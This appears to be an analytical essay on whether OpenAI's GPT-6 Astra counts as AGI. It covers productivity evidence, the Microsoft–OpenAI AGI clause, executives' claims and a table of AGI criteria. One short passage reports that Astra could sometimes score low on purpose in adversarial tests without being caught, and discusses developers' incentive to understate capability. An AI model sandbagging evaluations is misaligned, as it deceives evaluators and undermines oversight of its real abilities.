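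Fable did best at an obscure technical task. Mollick asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and he could find no public instructions for doing this. On its first attempt, Fable studied the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that suited the device.

In one business project, Fable had to come up with a company that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments were planning to build. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped before the business opened,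 partly because he worried that customers would get poor value for their money, so the trial doesn't show whether Fable can run a business as well as plan one.

Fable's weaknesses were mostly in judgment. It rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the next resembled a children's game. He had to point out each problem, and Fable then fixed it within minutes. He wasn't always sure whether to blame Fable's taste or his own instructions.

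Fable also wrote an economics paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the question important and the research design clever. But the paper was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Fable also didn't register its hypothesis and methods in advance, although he had asked it to. Mollick had spent less than an hour on a project that he thought would have taken a person months, and nobody had fully checked the results.

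Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". A single user's impressions can't establish how often such failures occur, and no human experts attempted the same projects for comparison. The examples are useful mainly because an automatic check would miss these kinds of weaknesses. A test could confirm that Fable's regression was correct, but would be unlikely to penalise the paper for being 182 pages long. Mollick also leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and notes that most jobs include more than using a computer. Even if Fable had met his definition, it might not have met an economic one.

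### Twelve times faster people and a twice as fast company

An agent's success on a task does not guarantee a useful result for the company. One example comes from Anthropic, whose internal data METR studied from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times.

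METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. But even accurate answers could be consistent with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose agents speed up 55% of the work twelvefold and leave the other 45% unchanged. The whole job then takes 45% + 55%/12, or about half as long. Even infinitely fast agents would make the whole job only 2.2 times as fast, because the unchanged work would still take 45% of the original time. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

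Part of the work that remains for people is choosing what to do. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with all of its central ideas and that models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one researcher credited an agent with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after the agent suggested a change. One staff member had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

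The twofold acceleration at Anthropic is nonetheless evidence that good benchmark results can have practical consequences. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it and is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, concluded that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. It also points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted, so someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have missed it.

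The true gain may be smaller than METR measured, because its index used easily checked tasks, the kind on which models tend to look best. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

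The effect so far looks smaller in OpenAI's own figures. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on a version of the Epoch index since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, even though agents' working time per researcher has grown elevenfold since the spring. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because agents' work in the summer may not affect a released model for months.

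### Observations that would separate the explanations

At least four things could cause a gap between test scores and completed work: agents don't learn on the job, the work is too messy for them, people can't check the results fast enough, or firms haven't reorganised. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one factor while keeping the model the same.

An agent may keep failing to launch training runs correctly because it doesn't know which of the company's computers are unreliable, something a colleague learned from bad experiences last year. To check, the company could give the same requests and files to skilled engineers on their first day. If they fail about as often as the agent does, the problem is a lack of local knowledge. The company could then repeat the test after the engineers and the agent had done similar work for three months. If only the engineers had improved,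 the agent would lack the ability to learn on the job, and it would probably score low on memory storage in the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues.

The company could test whether messy requests are the problem by having an expert rewrite a random half of 200 ordinary requests as complete specifications. If the agent completes 40% of the originals and 75% of the rewritten ones, its main weakness is finding out what people want. If the rewriting makes little difference, the agent probably can't do the work even when told exactly what is wanted. Mollick faced the same question on a smaller scale when he was unsure who was to blame for the joyless course website.

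Checking can limit output even when an agent is very capable. Suppose an agent writes ten reports a day, but the firm's only specialist can check four. The firm delivers four, and a faster agent wouldn't change that. Hiring a second specialist would double the output, but so would an agent whose reports needed half as much checking, so slow review is partly a problem of reliability. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work from OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, so faster reading alone wouldn't solve the problem.

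The clearest test for slow reorganisation would be for a firm to keep the same model for a year. If output per hour of human work kept rising, people would be learning to use an ability the model already had. If output levelled off after a few weeks and jumped when a new model arrived, the old model had lacked something the work needed. The firm would also need to keep its mix of work fixed, or staff could raise output by taking on only the jobs that suit the model. Few firms would volunteer to use an outdated model for a year, but a large one could keep a few teams on it and give the others each new release.

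Slow adoption is unlikely to explain most of the failed tasks in research at OpenAI, since the staff use agents constantly and still get complete results on fewer than half of the requests that would take a person two to four hours. Messy requests and missing local knowledge could account for many of the failures, and OpenAI's data can't separate those causes from the agents' lack of skill. In an insurance office that has barely tried an agent, however, AI's output may be low only because nobody has yet decided which claims to give it.

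## Who declares AGI: contracts, incentives and the claim of September 2026

An insurer that overestimates an AI agent loses its own money, but someone who declares AGI too early may profit at other people's expense. The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how such incentives work, because some of its terms depended on the arrival of AGI for almost seven years. During that time, the companies twice changed how they would decide whether AGI had arrived, and then removed the question from the contract.

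### From the board's judgment to $100 billion

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work but included no test, and OpenAI left the decision to its own board. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the clause from the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" to its removal.

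OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, because it would keep its most valuable technology for itself, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. OpenAI's need for Microsoft's money and computers was the main restraint on the board, since a declaration based on weak evidence could have driven away the partner that was paying for its next model. This restraint would weaken as OpenAI found other investors. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying investors the limited return they had agreed to and saying goodbye, leaving them to protest with no legal recourse.

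OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, and its 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly used that limit to define AGI. The news site The Information described the agreement in December 2024, relying on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the public knows the figure only from The Information's report. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

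Microsoft still gained from a late declaration, and it now had good protection against an early one. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, so the clause was less of a threat to Microsoft than it sounds.

The words "able to generate" could be disputed. Suppose OpenAI's systems earned $60 billion a year and cost $40 billion to run. If OpenAI paid out the $20 billion profit every year, investors would receive $100 billion after five years. If it spent the profit on training new models, they would never receive anything. Either way, OpenAI's lawyers could claim in the first year that the systems already had the *ability* to generate $100 billion, and Microsoft's lawyers could reply that nobody knows what a system will earn in five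 years.

### A panel with no published criteria

The companies replaced these terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025). It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end with AGI, but Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI.

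OpenAI still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft had less to lose than before. It now owned about 27% of OpenAI, so its stake would entitle it to roughly $270 million of every $1 billion that OpenAI stopped paying. Microsoft also had one reason to want an early declaration. The new agreement let it pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, its models had to stay within computing limits until OpenAI declared AGI.

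The panel could stop a premature declaration of AGI, but it apparently could not act until OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators, the panel could not have announced it.

The companies didn't publish the panel's criteria or say who would sit on it. In February 2026 they said only that the definition and the process were unchanged. With no public criteria, the outcome might have depended largely on who was chosen. Economists might have asked how many workers the system had replaced, and psychologists whether it could remember a conversation from the previous week.

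OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger from their contract on 27 April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a maximum total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". An accountant can check both the date and the amount. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Neither company gains or loses anything under these terms if somebody declares AGI.

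### Which criterion would have made the better contract

Suppose an author's contract with a publisher ends when the author writes a masterpiece. The two may never agree on whether that has happened. If the contract instead ends after 100,000 sales, they can check the sales figures, though a book's sales may not reflect its quality.

A profit threshold works like the sales figure. It suits investors because they get their money back before they lose their rights. But high profits are weak evidence of generality. The threshold also fits badly with the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence, if the exclusion was meant to keep a powerful technology out of one company's commercial control. Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft would have kept its rights even to a fully general system until that system could pay the early investors in full.

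The charter's definition would have been harder to apply, because the companies would have had to agree on what counted as "most" work and then probably pay for trials in real offices.

A cognitive criterion would have given a quicker answer. If the panel had used the ability tests of Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, it could have rejected a claim for GPT-5 at once, because the model scored 57% on them. The companies would still have needed a fixed set of private tasks and an outside evaluator.

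Private tasks make a high score hard to fake, but scoring low on purpose may be easy. Business Standard reports that in adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes do this without being caught. A contract that relies on test scores is therefore safer if the developer gains from a high score, as OpenAI would have here.

Investors would still have had good reason to reject a cognitive criterion. A system that matched people on every test but cost $60 an hour to run might earn very little, yet under that criterion it would have ended Microsoft's rights before the company had recovered its investment. Microsoft would presumably have wanted a larger share of the revenue in the meantime to accept that risk.

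### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Shortly before Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, reports that he also considered AGI "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and thought declaring it would not matter. In late 2025 he had said, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. These remarks are compatible only if the term is so loose that it hardly matters whether it applies.

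Brockman was more enthusiastic at the launch briefing on 3 September. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this exchange from a report by The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Brockman also said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

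Siegler concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term, which is what it has become. He blames OpenAI for much of the confusion, because its contract with Microsoft made the term so important. He thinks such proclamations will feed public hostility to AI.

Brockman's answer about the contract also affects how much weight his claim deserves as evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is AGI. If executives would claim AGI 90% of the time when it is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, their claim raises the chance only to 60%. If a panel will judge the claim in public, and executives would therefore claim AGI only 10% of the time when it isn't real, the same claim raises the chance to 90%. These numbers are invented, but the 2025 contract did expose OpenAI to that kind of public rejection, and by September 2026 it no longer did.

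OpenAI still had commercial reasons to encourage the idea. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, agreed with Altman about the marketing but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The need to raise money may also explain why the claim stayed informal, since investors might sue over a false statement in official documents, but a remark about an "era" is hard to prove wrong.

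### Huang's declaration

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's head had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI".

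Huang also wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were coming. According to Fortune (2026), he had deleted an earlier post that put the number used for training at 300,000. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its customers, and Crusoe was raising about $3 billion. Both companies could expect to benefit if investors believed their products had created AGI.

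It was at least Huang's third such statement of the year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, and he pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By his standard, an app that was a craze for two months would qualify, which makes it much weaker than any test that requires the company to survive.

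On 26 August Huang told investors that AGI had already arrived for many tasks, according to Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra*. That claim could be true even if AI did some tasks very well and others very badly. In September he gave no definition of AGI, so nobody could tell whether he had a new standard or thought Astra had met an old one.

On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and argued that no laboratory could safely keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He didn't deny that Astra was AGI. But the contrast with Huang's post shows that a person can take a model's abilities very seriously without declaring a milestone, and that OpenAI's leaders had reasons to avoid a triumphant announcement as well as reasons to make one.

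Huang's financial stake is a reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't make his claim false. Financial interest also doesn't reliably predict what executives will say. Anthropic also raises money on the promise of very capable AI, yet Xataka reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AGI was still some years away. Microsoft's Satya Nadella thought it was far off, although his company owns a large part of OpenAI.

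### The replies

Walsh would be amazed if Astra matched all human mental abilities, and promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He regards ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of one part of intelligence and doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI. His challenge is useful because anyone with access to the model can look for such tasks. However, it would rule out AGI because of one strange gap, even one with no practical consequences.

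Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on what societies choose to reward, and that another of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That argument counts equally against a confident claim that Astra is not AGI.

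In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Gary Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts got early access and sceptics did not. After Huang's post, he accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes that reply and disagrees with both men. In August 2025, Forrester had published its own criteria, which defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected a "competent" first stage between 2026 and 2030, and now judges that Astra has only just reached it.

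Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down in advance, which neither Huang nor Brockman did. But its first stage requires a system only to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system can reach it without being autonomous or general. Forrester also concedes that Astra collaborates poorly and lost whatever it learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the run ended. A reader who applied Forrester's definition instead of its first stage could easily reach the opposite verdict. Forrester has a commercial interest too, since the article ends by inviting clients to book a session on next steps.

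### Eight tasks out of ten

In his replies to the claims about Astra, Marcus referred to a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. They chose ten tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays and bet at odds of 10 to 1 on what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, describes the threshold as at least eight of the ten tasks, a result Marcus and Brundage would treat as strong evidence of generality.

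The test has some good features. A sceptic and an optimist agreed on it before the systems existed, the tasks differ greatly from each other, and it allows two failures, so a single odd weakness can't decide the result. On 3 September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, far below the eight required.

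Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. The objection is strong if AGI means matching people, because hardly any human could write a prize-winning book and also make a Nobel-class discovery. The test is better suited to checking whether a system matches the best people in several fields, so a system that fails it may still be at ordinary human level.

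Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then relied on the ten tasks instead. The dates don't fully support this, since Marcus made the bet about ten months before that definition appeared. But he had both standards available in September 2026 and chose the one that very few humans could meet. The bet and his reputation as a sceptic also give Marcus a stake in the outcome.

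### Astra under each criterion

On 10 September the AGI Society checked Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. It found evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. It had direct evidence for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and operating a computer (72.6% on OSWorld 2.0). Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

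The society's list of tests and benchmarks includes some well beyond what a language model normally does: a robot that makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, another that attends university, and driverless cars whose crash rates researchers compare with those of human drivers. Someone who restricts AGI to mental tasks can ignore these tests.

The comparison also shows the risk of crediting Astra with other models' work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra was used to formalise and check it. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence about OpenAI's research but much weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

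The table applies the main criteria to Astra. "Untested" means that nobody appears to have published a result for Astra itself.

| Criterion | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Earlier GPT models only | Untested |
| Robot makes coffee in a strange kitchen | None | Untested |
| Battery of mental abilities, 100% required | None; GPT-5 scored 57% | Untested |
| "Levels of AGI", Competent level | No standard set of tasks exists | Undecided |
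| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness | Passes with its reasoning kept, but ARC Prize doesn't treat this as proof of AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench, with no human score for comparison | Not shown |
| Nilsson's employment test | No trial in whole jobs | Untested |
| $100 billion for OpenAI's early investors | No public finding | Not shown, and no longer in the contract |
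| World output growing 30% a year | Growth is nowhere near this | Fails |
| Autonomous Level in the Survival Game | None | Untested |
| Turning $100,000 into $1 million | None | Untested |
| Eight of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | Fails on that estimate |
| Forrester's "competent" stage | Forrester's own assessment | Barely passes |

Huang could defend his claim with the ARC-AGI-3 row, and Marcus could defend his with the row for the ten tasks. Most other rows contain no verdict. Some of the missing tests, such as a trial in whole jobs, would be expensive, but outside evaluators could run the ability battery on a released model for far less than Nvidia invested in OpenAI. There is no result partly because the people making the claims had little to gain from one. OpenAI already had publicity that a low memory score would have undermined.

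### From AGI to other thresholds

OpenAI seems to have issued no formal declaration or retraction by early December. In October Live Science reported that the company had abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. On 1 December Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Most definitions of AGI require less than that, but the article doesn't mention him using the term.

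OpenAI meanwhile proposed a different kind of threshold. In an essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each level of capability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these levels.

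Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, and using it avoids arguments about which jobs or mental abilities matter. But people are poor at guessing the exact next word, so it isn't a useful way to compare models with people. This is a serious drawback for a limit that OpenAI defines relative to people.

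The incentives would also be the reverse of those in the Microsoft contract. OpenAI could have escaped payments by showing that it had reached AGI, whereas a developer that reaches a safety threshold has to prove that its safeguards work before going further. It therefore gains by making its model look less capable, for example by measuring perplexity on unusually difficult text. OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress on the measure, but a shared standard would require someone other than the developers to choose the text and measure perplexity on it.
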